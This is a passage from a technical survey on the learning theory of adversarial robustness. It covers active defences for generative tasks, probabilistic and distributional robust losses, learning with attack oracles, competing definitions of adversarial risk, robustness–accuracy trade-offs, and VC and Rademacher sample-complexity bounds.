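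In a generative task, a question can have many valid answers. Two valid answers can disagree, so the disagreement check no longer detects errors. Gluch and colleagues show that the theorem itself can fail, at least when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task in which each input contains the state of a long computation and a short proof of its level ℓ, the number of steps that produced it. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still lets a model compute on them.

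No published model is safe in this setting. An attacker can start at a low level and keep feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions. Each valid answer raises the level from ℓ to at least ℓ + √ℓ, so reaching level S takes about 2√S rounds, or about 2,000 rounds for level one million. A model trained with about S steps of computation cannot keep answering correctly far beyond level S, so it eventually fails on some question. The attacker then sends an encrypted version of that question, which the flagging rule cannot distinguish from a natural input.

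A defender who can compute after the input arrives can succeed easily by continuing from the state the input contains. The attacker cannot reach a level much above S, so about √S further steps are enough. This defender needs no advance training, so no attack of size S can fool every defender of size about √S. The task therefore has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. Gluch and colleagues call the defence that computes after seeing the input an active adversarial defence. In classification, an active defence would bring no such advantage, because the defender could publish f and use the later computation to flag disagreements.

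It is not known whether the theorem holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, or whether it can fail for classification at a smaller one. The defender's late computation also does not use the trained model, so it is a poor stand-in for a language model that reasons for longer before answering. The evidence on real systems is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Zaremba and others, in which more reasoning made models more robust to many kinds of attack. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and others of image classifiers that adapt to each input at test time, in which none of the defences tested did better than fixed models against attacks designed to account for the adaptation.

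### Random perturbations in place of a search

Some errors are so rare within a perturbation set that only a deliberate search would find them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a loss that ignores such errors, using a probability distribution on the perturbations of each input and a chosen tolerance ρ. The loss on (x, y) is 1 if a random perturbation fools h with probability greater than ρ, and 0 otherwise. At ρ = 0 this equals the robust loss, except when the perturbations that fool h have total probability zero.

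In one dimension, the change makes little difference. If the shifts of up to 0.1 in the earlier example are uniformly random, an input at distance t from the threshold of 0.5 crosses it with probability (0.1 − t)/0.2. This exceeds ρ when t is below 0.1 − 0.2ρ, so the probabilistic risk is 0.2 − 0.4ρ. When ρ = 0.01, this is 19.6%, compared with a robust risk of 20%. The average error rate under random shifts is only 5%.

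In many dimensions the difference is large, because a random perturbation hardly moves the input in the one direction that matters. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour photograph, 99% of random points lie less than about 4.2% of the radius from the centre in any given direction. Robey and colleagues study two normally distributed classes of inputs, with perturbations drawn from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistic risk and the lowest possible ordinary risk shrinks like 1/√d for every fixed ρ above zero, but it need not shrink when ρ = 0.

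Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how little this guarantees against an attacker who searches. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the classifier's loss to find a perturbation that increases it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Clean inputs | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Under PGD attack |
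|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| On inputs found by PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust, Robey and colleagues | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The method that does best against random perturbations does worst against the search, even worse than ordinary training. Probabilistic robustness suits noise, wear and accidents, but it does not protect against an attacker who can run an optimiser.

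Ignoring rare errors can reduce the number of examples needed. For any small ρ₀, Robey and colleagues construct a class that takes on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples to learn at ρ = 0, but only a constant number at any ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. This does not show that every class offers such a saving.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found that the relaxation does not in general remove the main difficulty of robust learning. They describe a "lazy" attacker who draws a random perturbation instead of searching for one. For every ρ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner (one that must output a member of the class) can learn from any number of examples. In this construction, the attacker draws perturbations uniformly from an ordinary ball.

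Their construction relies on the loss jumping from 0 to 1 when the probability of error in a ball exceeds ρ. It uses m balls that don't overlap and one hypothesis for each string of m bits. In every ball, all the hypotheses err on the same region of probability exactly ρ, which alone gives a loss of 0. A hypothesis whose string has i-th bit 1 also errs on a tiny extra region of ball i that no other hypothesis shares, and this raises its loss there to 1. The losses therefore form every possible pattern on the m centres, although the hypotheses themselves cannot shatter even two points.

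Proper learning becomes possible again if the loss rises gradually. Let p be the probability that a random perturbation fools h on a given example, and replace the jump at ρ with the loss min(p/ρ, 1). A perturbation drawn without regard to h is like a fixed attack, so the ordinary VC bounds hold for it. They still hold after averaging over all such perturbations, and a loss that changes gradually with this average inherits them. If L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes, picking the hypothesis with the lowest training loss works with a number of examples of order

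(d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

For min(p/ρ, 1), L is proportional to 1/ρ, so tightening ρ from 10% to 1% multiplies the main term by about 100.

A learner can also keep the sharp cut-off if it is compared with classifiers judged by a stricter one. Raman and colleagues minimise the training loss at a tolerance ρ* below ρ. They prove that the output's risk at tolerance ρ is at most ε above the lowest risk in the class at tolerance ρ*. The proof uses a loss that rises steadily from 0 at p = ρ* to 1 at p = ρ. This loss lies between the two sharp ones, and because it rises gradually, its training average is close to its expected value. The main term of the sample size grows like d/(ρ − ρ*)², which tends to infinity as ρ* approaches ρ.

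The same argument gives a guarantee for robust ERM, the rule that minimises the worst-case loss on the training sample, on every class of finite VC dimension. With a number of examples whose main term grows like d/ρ², robust ERM outputs a predictor whose probabilistic risk is at most ε above the lowest robust risk in the class. This holds for any fixed distribution over the perturbations, and the learner doesn't need to know which one. So even where robust ERM fails against an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation, random perturbations rarely reveal the failure.

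Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, combine search and chance. For each input x, the attacker chooses a distribution u from a permitted family Q(x), and chance then draws the altered input z from u. The quantity to minimise is

E over (x, y) from D of [ max over u in Q(x) of Pr over z from u { h(z) ≠ y } ].

This risk equals the robust risk if every distribution in each family puts all its weight on a single input. It equals the average risk under random perturbations if each family contains only one distribution, because the attacker then has no choice.

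If each family has at most k distributions and the class has finite VC dimension, proper learning is possible. For each training example, the learner draws about (1/ε²)·log(1/ε) altered inputs from each distribution, and it then minimises the empirical loss. The number of clean examples needed grows only with log k, but the number of altered inputs to process grows in proportion to k. An infinite family is also manageable if every distribution in it is within ε′ of one of k representatives in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). The guarantee then weakens by at most ε′.

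Ahmadi and colleagues apply this to randomised smoothing, a defence that adds normally distributed noise to an input before classifying it. The attacker moves x to x′ and the defender adds noise, so the classifier receives a draw from a normal distribution centred on x′. If the move is one tenth of the noise's standard deviation, this distribution is within 0.04 of the one centred on x. Training on noisy copies of the clean inputs is then enough to bound the loss under attack, with an extra term of 4 percentage points. If the move is one standard deviation, the extra term is 38 points and the bound is nearly useless.

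Such a defence uses fresh randomness for every input. Ahmadi and colleagues show how to remove it by fixing t random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. Suppose the randomised classifier's expected error is at most 5%, counting the worst altered version of each input. If t is 10,000 times the logarithm of 100 times the number of altered versions, then with 99% probability over the draws, the vote errs under attack on at most 13.5% of examples. For the 17^784 altered images described earlier, this comes to about 22 million votes per answer. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, they used just 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed random filters, a setup the theorem doesn't cover. The vote reached 63.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. Its accuracy was higher, at 67.0%, under AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. AutoAttack is normally harder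 to resist than PGD, so this suggests that at least one of the attacks was not working well and that the true robust accuracy may be lower.

### When the learner does not know the perturbation set

So far the learner has known which alterations to expect. Some defences use this knowledge during training, and others, such as randomised smoothing, also use it at test time. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro ask what a learner can do if it can learn about the possible alterations only through attacks on its own predictors. The attacker is as strong as before, but the learner has less information.

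A perfect attack oracle takes a predictor g and a labeled example (x, y). If some z in U(x) has g(z) ≠ y, the oracle returns such a z. Otherwise, it confirms that g predicts y everywhere in U(x). The learner may query the oracle on any predictor and any labeled example, including examples outside its training sample. Its complexity includes the number of queries as well as the number of examples.

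*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser's thesis, shows that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle if and only if it is online learnable. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an opponent may choose, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. A class is online learnable if some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence that a member of the class labels correctly.

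A mistake bound M helps when some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk. The learner queries the oracle about its current predictor on one fresh example after another. Each time the oracle returns a fooling input z, the learner treats z, with the label y, as a mistake and updates its predictor. This happens at most M times, so the learner uses at most M + 1 predictors. It stops when the oracle finds no fooling input for the current predictor on k examples in a row. A predictor with robust risk above ε passes this test with probability at most exp(−εk), so k = ln((M + 1)/δ)/ε examples per predictor are enough to ensure that the final predictor has robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

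For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, the learner can predict by a majority vote of those that still fit everything it has seen. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most M = 9 mistakes. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a predictor must get through 139 examples without a mistake, and the learner needs at most 1,390 examples and 1,390 queries in total. By the union bound from the realizable case, a learner that knows the perturbation sets needs 231 examples, so one that doesn't know them needs about six times as many with this method.

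No learner can robustly learn thresholds on the real line, an infinite class, from a perfect attack oracle alone. Without an attacker, 106 examples were enough to learn them for the same ε and δ. But thresholds fail the condition in the thesis because they are not online learnable. An opponent can always present a point between the largest known 0 and the smallest known 1, and declare whichever label the learner didn't predict.

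*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* quantifies this by choosing one threshold at random from a finite list and building the perturbation sets around it. After each query to the oracle, on average at least a quarter of the remaining thresholds are still possible, so the number of queries must be at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of thresholds. The learner therefore needs at least 5 queries for 1,024 thresholds and 10 for about a million, and this minimum grows without limit as the list gets longer.

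These results depend on a perfect oracle, because the learner must be able to conclude that no fooling input exists when the oracle returns nothing. An attack program can miss fooling inputs, so a predictor may still have a high robust risk even when the program finds none.

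## What counts as an error on a perturbed input

In most of the work described so far, a classifier errs on an altered input x′ if its answer differs from y, the label of the original input x. Gluch and colleagues instead compared the answer with the correct label of x′. The two rules agree as long as no permitted change alters the correct label. Otherwise, which of two classifiers has the lower error can depend on the rule, and so can whether a class is learnable.

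### Three losses

Suppose that a function c gives the true label of every possible input, so that y = c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what they compare the classifier's answer h(x′) with:

- corrupted instance: the attacker wins if h(x′) ≠ c(x), the true label of the original input;
- prediction change: the attacker wins if h(x′) ≠ h(x), the classifier's own answer on the original input;
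- error region: the attacker wins if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), the true label of the altered input.

In each case, the risk is the probability that, for a fresh x, the attacker wins with some x′ in U(x). The corrupted-instance risk is the robust risk defined earlier. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call it "constant in the ball", because when U(x) is a ball around x, h has to give one answer throughout it. They call the error-region risk "exact in the ball", because h has to agree with c at every point of the ball. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, call these two risks stability loss and true-label loss, respectively.

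In the earlier threshold example, with a true threshold of 0.5 and shifts of up to 0.1, the risks are as follows.

| Classifier | No attack | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 (the true one) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only the error-region risk is zero for a perfect classifier. The true threshold always gives the correct label, but its corrupted-instance risk is 0.2. For example, an attacker can move an input from 0.45 to 0.52, where the correct label is 1. The answer 1 then counts as an error because the original input's label was 0.

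The threshold 0.55 is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, so its ordinary risk is 5%. The attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.65 into that strip, so its error-region risk is 25%. The corrupted-instance risk is the same for this threshold as for the true one, 0.5. It is lower than the error-region risk at 0.55 but higher at 0.5, so a bound on either risk is not a bound on the other.

A classifier that always answers 1 has a prediction-change risk of zero, although it is wrong half the time. Prediction change ignores correctness, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth from images, reports both for this reason. Rain or a warped picture may change the true motion, and checking answers against it would then require ambiguous judgments about what the true motion is.

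The ordinary, prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks all need only the original label y. The corrupted-instance risk is at least as large as each of the other two and at most their sum. If h(x′) differs from h(x), the two predictions can't both equal y, so every prediction change gives the attacker a corrupted-instance error. The upper bound holds because such an error requires either a wrong prediction on x or a change of prediction.

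If no permitted change alters the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal. If h is also right on every original input, all three risks are equal. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable for some image tasks, but not in general. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner can evaluate the corrupted-instance loss on training data, whereas the error-region loss requires true labels for altered inputs, which may not resemble anything in the data.

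### How a small error region grows

Under the error-region loss, a perfect classifier is safe from attack, but a nearly perfect one may not be. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs of n random bits, some of which an attacker can flip. They prove that for every labeling function and every classifier with an ordinary risk of 1%, the attacker can raise the risk to 50% by flipping at most 1.52√n bits per input. When n is large, 1.17√n flips are enough (117 bits out of 10,000), and twice as many raise the risk to 99%.

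The proof considers a classifier that is wrong on 1% of all n-bit strings. The attacker succeeds on any string close enough to one of the misclassified strings. By the isoperimetric inequality, the set of errors that is hardest to reach is a ball, such as all strings with fewer than a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so a ball holding 1% of the strings ends about 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16√n ones, below the mean. Flipping that many bits brings half of all strings into the ball. The result covers only uniformly random bits, so it does not apply to photographs.

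The choice of loss also affects how robust a trained classifier appears. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard algorithm for learning monotone conjunctions, functions that output 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. With 100-bit inputs, the algorithm starts with all 100 bits in the set and removes a bit whenever an example labeled 1 has a 0 there. If the true set has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million has the label 1. Such strings almost never appeared in training, so the algorithm kept all 100 bits. It takes about 50 bit flips to make this classifier output 1, so it looks robust under prediction change and corrupted instance. But about 10 flips can change the true label to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0, which counts as an error under the error-region definition.

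### Learning can become expensive or impossible

Because small errors grow under attack, learning also requires more training examples. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) study attackers who can move an input by a small fraction ρ of its typical length. They prove that learning linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs with n coordinates then requires at least 2^(kρ²n) examples, for some constant k > 0. Without an attack, a number polynomial in n is enough. The lower bound holds even if the error-region risk only has to be at most 0.9 with probability 0.51.

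The argument starts with two linear classifiers, c₁ and c₂, that disagree on at most a 1/(100m) fraction of inputs, where m is the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%, no training example falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot determine which one produced the labels. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its ordinary risk is at least of order 1/m when the labels come from one of the two. The attacker then enlarges this small error region, as in the case of random bits.

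More data improves the learner's robustness very slowly. By the 2018 bound, if inputs are 10,000 random bits and the ordinary risk is one in a million, an attacker can raise the risk to 50% by flipping about 263 bits. If the ordinary risk is one in a trillion, 372 flips are enough. Cutting the ordinary risk by a factor of a million therefore raises the bound on the flips needed by only about 40%.

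If the distribution can be arbitrary, even unlimited data may not help. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the correct labeling rule is either c₁, which outputs the first bit of the input, or c₂, which outputs the second. Under D, the first two bits are always equal, so the rules agree on every natural input and no sample can show which is correct. If an attacker flips one of these bits, the rules disagree, and h's answer is wrong under one of them. The sum of h's error-region risks under the two rules is therefore 1 or more, which means that h has a risk of 1/2 or higher under one of the rules.

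Under the error-region loss, no nontrivial class of functions on bit strings is efficiently learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains a single function or two functions that differ on every input.

Fixing the distribution can restore learnability. For monotone conjunctions on uniformly random bits, Gourdeau and colleagues find that polynomially many examples suffice if the attacker can flip a number of bits proportional to log n, but not if the number grows faster. To see why more flips prevent this, take two conjunctions that each depend on a different set of 40 bits. Each is true on about one string in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, whichever conjunction is the target. Yet on about half of all strings, 20 flips make one conjunction true while the other stays false.

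The learner lacks labels, not computing power. If it can query the label of any input, it can find a monotone conjunction exactly with n queries, which brings its error-region risk to zero. It starts with a string of ones, changes each bit to 0 in turn while leaving the others at 1, and records which changes turn the label to 0.

### Why the positive theorems still hold

These results do not contradict the theorems that guarantee robust learning for every class of finite VC dimension, because those theorems use the corrupted-instance loss. Under that loss, the learner knows from each training pair (x, y) that the required label is y on all of U(x). As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains, an earlier proof by Montasser and others relies on adding these perturbed inputs to the sample. The learner cannot do this under the error-region loss, because it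 doesn't know the perturbed inputs' labels.

Under the error-region loss, the true function has zero risk, so learning a class that contains it means reaching a risk of at most ε. The corrupted-instance guarantee only requires a risk within ε of the lowest in the class, which may itself be high. In the example with two equal bits, suppose that 00 and 11 are equally likely. An attacker can turn either pair into 01, and any answer on 01 is wrong for one of them. Every classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of exactly 1/2, while the true rule has a risk of 1. If both constant functions belong to the class, a learner can meet the guarantee by picking either one.

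The same happens with random n-bit strings. Any classifier gives one of its two answers on at least half of all strings, and an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can force that answer on about 99% of them. If the true labels are evenly split, the corrupted-instance risk is therefore at least about 49% for every classifier. The theorems still hold, but their guarantees are weak for such data.

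Balcan and colleagues show what a learner can still guarantee under the error-region loss when some function in the class is correct everywhere. Like the earlier defence for thresholds, their learner guarantees an answer only if every hypothesis that fits the training sample gives that answer. In the example with two equal bits, the learner can guarantee its answers on natural inputs once only c₁ and c₂ fit the sample, but it can never do so on an input whose first two bits differ.

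### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict. They do in the running example if the true threshold is moved to 0.9. The perfect classifier then has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.2, while one that always answers 0 has a risk of 0.1. A classifier with threshold a between 0.9 and 1 has an ordinary risk of a − 0.9 and a corrupted-instance risk of 1.1 − a, so raising a reduces the corrupted-instance risk by the same amount as it increases the ordinary risk.

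In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the definition of adversarial risk. They count an altered input against a classifier only if a reference classifier g, such as a human viewer, gives it the same label as the original. They also exclude inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, since the ordinary risk already covers those. If g is the true labeling, the perfect classifier above has zero adversarial risk.

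Their main theorem assumes that g is Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower ordinary risk. Any classifier that minimises the ordinary risk plus λ times the new adversarial risk is then also Bayes optimal, for every λ ≥ 0. For the 0–1 loss, this holds because a classifier that agrees with g has the lowest possible ordinary risk and zero adversarial risk, so any classifier with a higher ordinary risk has a higher total.

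For the usual corrupted-instance loss, Suggala and colleagues prove the same result under a margin condition, which requires that the attacker can move almost no input to a point where the optimal answer is different. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets this condition, a large enough λ makes the minimiser less accurate. They tested this on points in two squares separated by a gap, with 30% of labels flipped at random. The trained linear classifier's ordinary risk stayed at the optimal 0.3 when the attacker could move points by at most half the gap. For larger moves, its ordinary risk rose when λ was large.

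The theorem allows every possible function and assumes an optimal reference. With a less accurate reference, the conflict returns, because the optimal classifier has the lower ordinary risk and g has the lower adversarial risk. The new definition also does not make ordinary training safe. Suggala and colleagues construct linear classifiers whose ordinary risk is within 0.02 of the optimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95, even under the new definition. These classifiers put tiny weights on many irrelevant features, and an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

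Whether changing the definition is appropriate depends on what the label describes. If someone alters a medical scan so that it shows no abnormality, the patient is still ill, so the original label still applies. The conflict is real in this case, because the altered scan no longer contains the information needed for the right answer. If the task is instead to describe the submitted picture, penalising a correct description makes little sense.

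Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, keep the original label but question using one fixed radius for every input. They define the margin rate as the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point where a Bayes optimal classifier changes its answer. If the margin rate is at most ε, the most robust classifier's ordinary risk and the most accurate classifier's robust risk are each within ε of their optimum. In the original threshold example the margin rate is 2r, so a radius of 0.025 gives a margin rate of 0.05. They also construct distributions on which a slightly larger radius makes the most robust and most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

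They therefore propose a radius that varies from place to place. Around each training example, the classifier's prediction should stay the same up to, say, half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so that regions with different labels never overlap. This avoids contradictory requirements, but a real attacker doesn't have to make smaller changes near the boundary, so a low risk under this loss doesn't bound the error that an attacker with a fixed budget can cause.

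*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the trade-off as a fundamental limit, arguing that less sensitive models miss fine distinctions in the data. That argument holds when a model must give the same answer to inputs with different true labels. When the classes are well separated, a loss of accuracy must come from something else, such as too little data or too limited a model class. Consistent with this, Suggala and colleagues found that for small perturbations of two standard image sets, larger networks trained against attacks had lower ordinary risk.

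### When the alteration changes the true label

An attacker can also exploit a classifier's stability. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that altered the class human labelers assigned. The models kept their original answers, in some cases provably, and those answers were now wrong. They are errors under the error-region loss but not under the corrupted-instance loss. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on these images.

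Such changes occur on standard benchmarks too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people misclassified about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images produced by attacks on a leading model. Of 2,629 attacked images, 727 were judged invalid because people could not reliably see the labeled class in them. For 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Some of the measured robust risk therefore comes from images that no longer show the labeled class, and the study's test set excludes images that the attack can make invalid.

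Removing wrong labels from perturbed inputs requires human judgment. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) used human labelers to check large visual changes. It describes the alternative of limiting the size of the changes and accepting a small share of wrong labels. Ruling out wrong labels without human checks would mean allowing only changes that cannot alter the class, which is very restrictive.

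### When the risk is a well-defined probability

With continuous inputs, the robust risk is defined only if the set of inputs on which the attacker succeeds has a probability. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2021) shows that this condition can fail when probabilities are assigned only to Borel sets, the standard collection used in probability theory. A classifier may output 1 on a Borel set even though the set of points within distance r of it is not Borel. Extending the collection to its universal completion fixes this for every classifier whose decision region is Borel. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the risk is well defined for the larger family of Lebesgue measurable regions. The problem never arises for digital images or bit strings, which have only finitely many possible values.

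## Bounds that hold for every classifier in a class at once

Under the corrupted-instance loss, a learner can, at least in principle, compute each hypothesis's robust loss on the sample. Write R̂_U(h) for the average of these losses, the robust training error of h. Uniform convergence means that this average is close to the robust risk for all hypotheses at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

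|R̂_U(h) − R_U(h)| ≤ ε/2 for every h in H.

The learner picks ĥ after seeing the sample, and the attacker picks z after seeing ĥ. The inequality still applies to ĥ because it holds for every h and the robust loss accounts for every z in U(x). As in the case without an attacker, the robust risk of robust ERM is then within ε of the lowest in H. Uniform convergence also bounds the robust risk of any other member of H, such as one found by a heuristic, provided that its robust training error can be computed.

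Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give uniform convergence for finite classes, but for infinite classes the proof has to count patterns of robust losses. Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension, d_U, as the size of the largest set of labeled examples on which the hypotheses' robust losses form every pattern of 0s and 1s. The ordinary sample-size theorem needs only a loss that is 0 or 1 on each example, so it also covers robust losses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the theorem in that general form, which gives a sample size of order (d_U + log(1/δ))/ε² under attack. The size of d_U still has to be determined.

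### Finitely many altered versions

Suppose that every perturbation set has at most k members. Then m examples have at most km altered versions between them, and a hypothesis's labels on those km points determine its robust loss on all m examples. By a standard counting result, Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label km points in at most (ekm/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. If the robust losses form all 2^m patterns, then

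2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster with m, so the inequality fails once m exceeds a constant multiple of d·log k. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) makes the same argument with a cruder count and gets d·log(dk).

With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the inequality implies that d_U is at most 153. Part of that increase comes from the counting argument, since for k = 1 the same inequality gives a bound of 30, although the true value is 10. For the images of 28 by 28 pixels with 17^784 altered versions, d_U is at most about 3,218 times d. So robust ERM works on such images for any class of finite VC dimension, but this bound on the sample size can be thousands of times the ordinary one.

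Attias and colleagues cover a larger set of classifiers, all mixtures of hypotheses in H. A mixture's loss can be any number between 0 and 1, so counting patterns is no longer enough. Their sample size is of order (d·k·log k + log(1/δ))/ε². It grows slightly faster than linearly in k, rather than logarithmically, so the bound is useful only if the attacker has few options. It still improved on a 2015 bound by Feige, Mansour and Schapire, which covered only finite classes and grew like 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁴ is 160,000, compared with 400 for 1/ε².

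### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

With infinitely many altered versions, counting them is no help, but for linear classifiers there is a formula for the worst one. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier output the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. An attacker who adds a vector v to x changes the margin by y(w·v). If v can have length at most r in some norm, the attacker can lower the margin by at most r‖w‖_*, where

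‖w‖_* = max of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker can always achieve this maximum, so the classifier withstands every permitted attack on (x, y) exactly when

y(w·x + b) > r‖w‖_*.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm, which limits the change in each coordinate separately, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 has margin 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 at x = (0.5, 0.25) with label +1. Suppose the attack radius is r = 0.4. The Euclidean norm of w is 5, so a Euclidean attacker can lower the margin by 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, to 0.5. The best such attack moves x to (0.26, −0.07), which the classifier still labels correctly. Under the maximum norm, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the attacker can lower the margin by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, to −0.3. Subtracting 0.4 from both coordinates achieves this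 by moving x to (0.1, −0.15), which the classifier mislabels because 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

The two norms differ far more when inputs have many coordinates. If all 784 weights of a classifier equal 1/28, its Euclidean norm is 1 but its dual norm for a maximum-norm attack is 28. Changing every pixel by 0.01 can then lower the margin by 0.28.

### When an attack changes the VC dimension

Linear classifiers on n coordinates have VC dimension n + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that d_U is also n + 1 if the attacker can add any vector from a bounded convex set that is symmetric about the origin, such as a ball in any of the usual norms. The attack therefore doesn't change the order of the required sample size.

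Their proof rescales each classifier so that ‖w‖_* = 1. The margin of an example is then its signed distance from the decision boundary, and the attack succeeds if this distance is at most r. On m examples, each classifier produces a list of m distances that is a linear function of w and b, so all these lists lie in a linear space of dimension at most n + 1. If m is larger than n + 1, there are numbers c₁, …, c_m, not all zero, whose weighted sum with every list of distances is zero. We can flip all their signs if necessary so that the c's add up to at least zero. Subtracting r from every distance then makes the weighted sum at most zero. A classifier that withstood the attack exactly where c is positive would make this sum positive, so no classifier produces that pattern of losses.

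A stronger attacker can lower the dimension. If the attacker can change j of the coordinates without limit, any classifier that gives any of them nonzero weight is always wrong under attack, so d_U falls to n + 1 − j.

For other classes, d_U can be much larger than d. Cullina and colleagues give an example using points with m integer coordinates. Each hypothesis outputs 1 at a single point p and 0 everywhere else, so no hypothesis outputs 1 at two points, and d = 1. The attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1. There are m examples with label 0, and the i-th has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others. If p consists of 0s and 1s, the attacker can move the i-th example to p exactly when the i-th coordinate of p is 0. The 2^m possible choices of p therefore produce all 2^m patterns of robust losses.

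A learner could still do well on these examples without any data by picking p = (1, …, 1), against which no attack succeeds. A large d_U raises the upper bound on the sample size, but it doesn't prove that a learner needs more examples. Cullina and colleagues left open whether an attack can raise the sample complexity at all. For some classes of finite VC dimension, uniform convergence fails, and so does robust ERM. But Hanneke and Shaeiri have since shown that a learner allowed to output a predictor outside the class needs no more examples, up to constant factors, than it would without an attack.

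*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a condition that rules out this kind of failure. The margin set of a hypothesis h contains every input that the attacker can perturb to change h's answer. The robust loss on an input x is 1 exactly when h is wrong on x or x lies in the margin set. If the class of hypotheses and the class of their margin sets both have finite VC dimension, and the two dimensions sum to s, then d_U is at most of order s·log s and robust ERM works. For example, thresholds have VC dimension 1. Under shifts of up to 0.1, their margin sets are intervals of length 0.2, which have VC dimension 2, so s = 1 + 2 = 3.

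### Bounds that depend on margins and weights

The sample size for linear classifiers grows with n even if the data leave a wide gap between the classes. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity can avoid this. Give each training example a random sign σ_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a set of functions g is

E over σ of [ sup over g of (1/m)·Σ σ_i g(x_i, y_i) ],

which measures how well the functions can match random signs on this particular sample. If they match almost any signs, good performance on the sample is weak evidence about fresh examples.

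Under attack, g(x, y) is the lowest margin that the attacker can force. Choose a margin γ above zero, and define the margin loss as 1 if the forced margin is at most 0, falling steadily to 0 as it rises to γ. A theorem stated by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

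robust risk ≤ average margin loss on the sample + (2/γ)·(adversarial Rademacher complexity) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

For linear classifiers, the dual-norm formula shows what the attack adds. It subtracts r‖w‖_* from the margin of every example. Since this amount is the same for all of them, it multiplies only the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m. Let the attacker's limit r be in the q-norm and let the weights have p-norm at most W, where 2 stands for the Euclidean norm, ∞ for the maximum norm and 1 for the sum of absolute values. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the attack raises the Rademacher complexity by at most

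r·W·max(n^(1 − 1/p − 1/q), 1) / (2√m).

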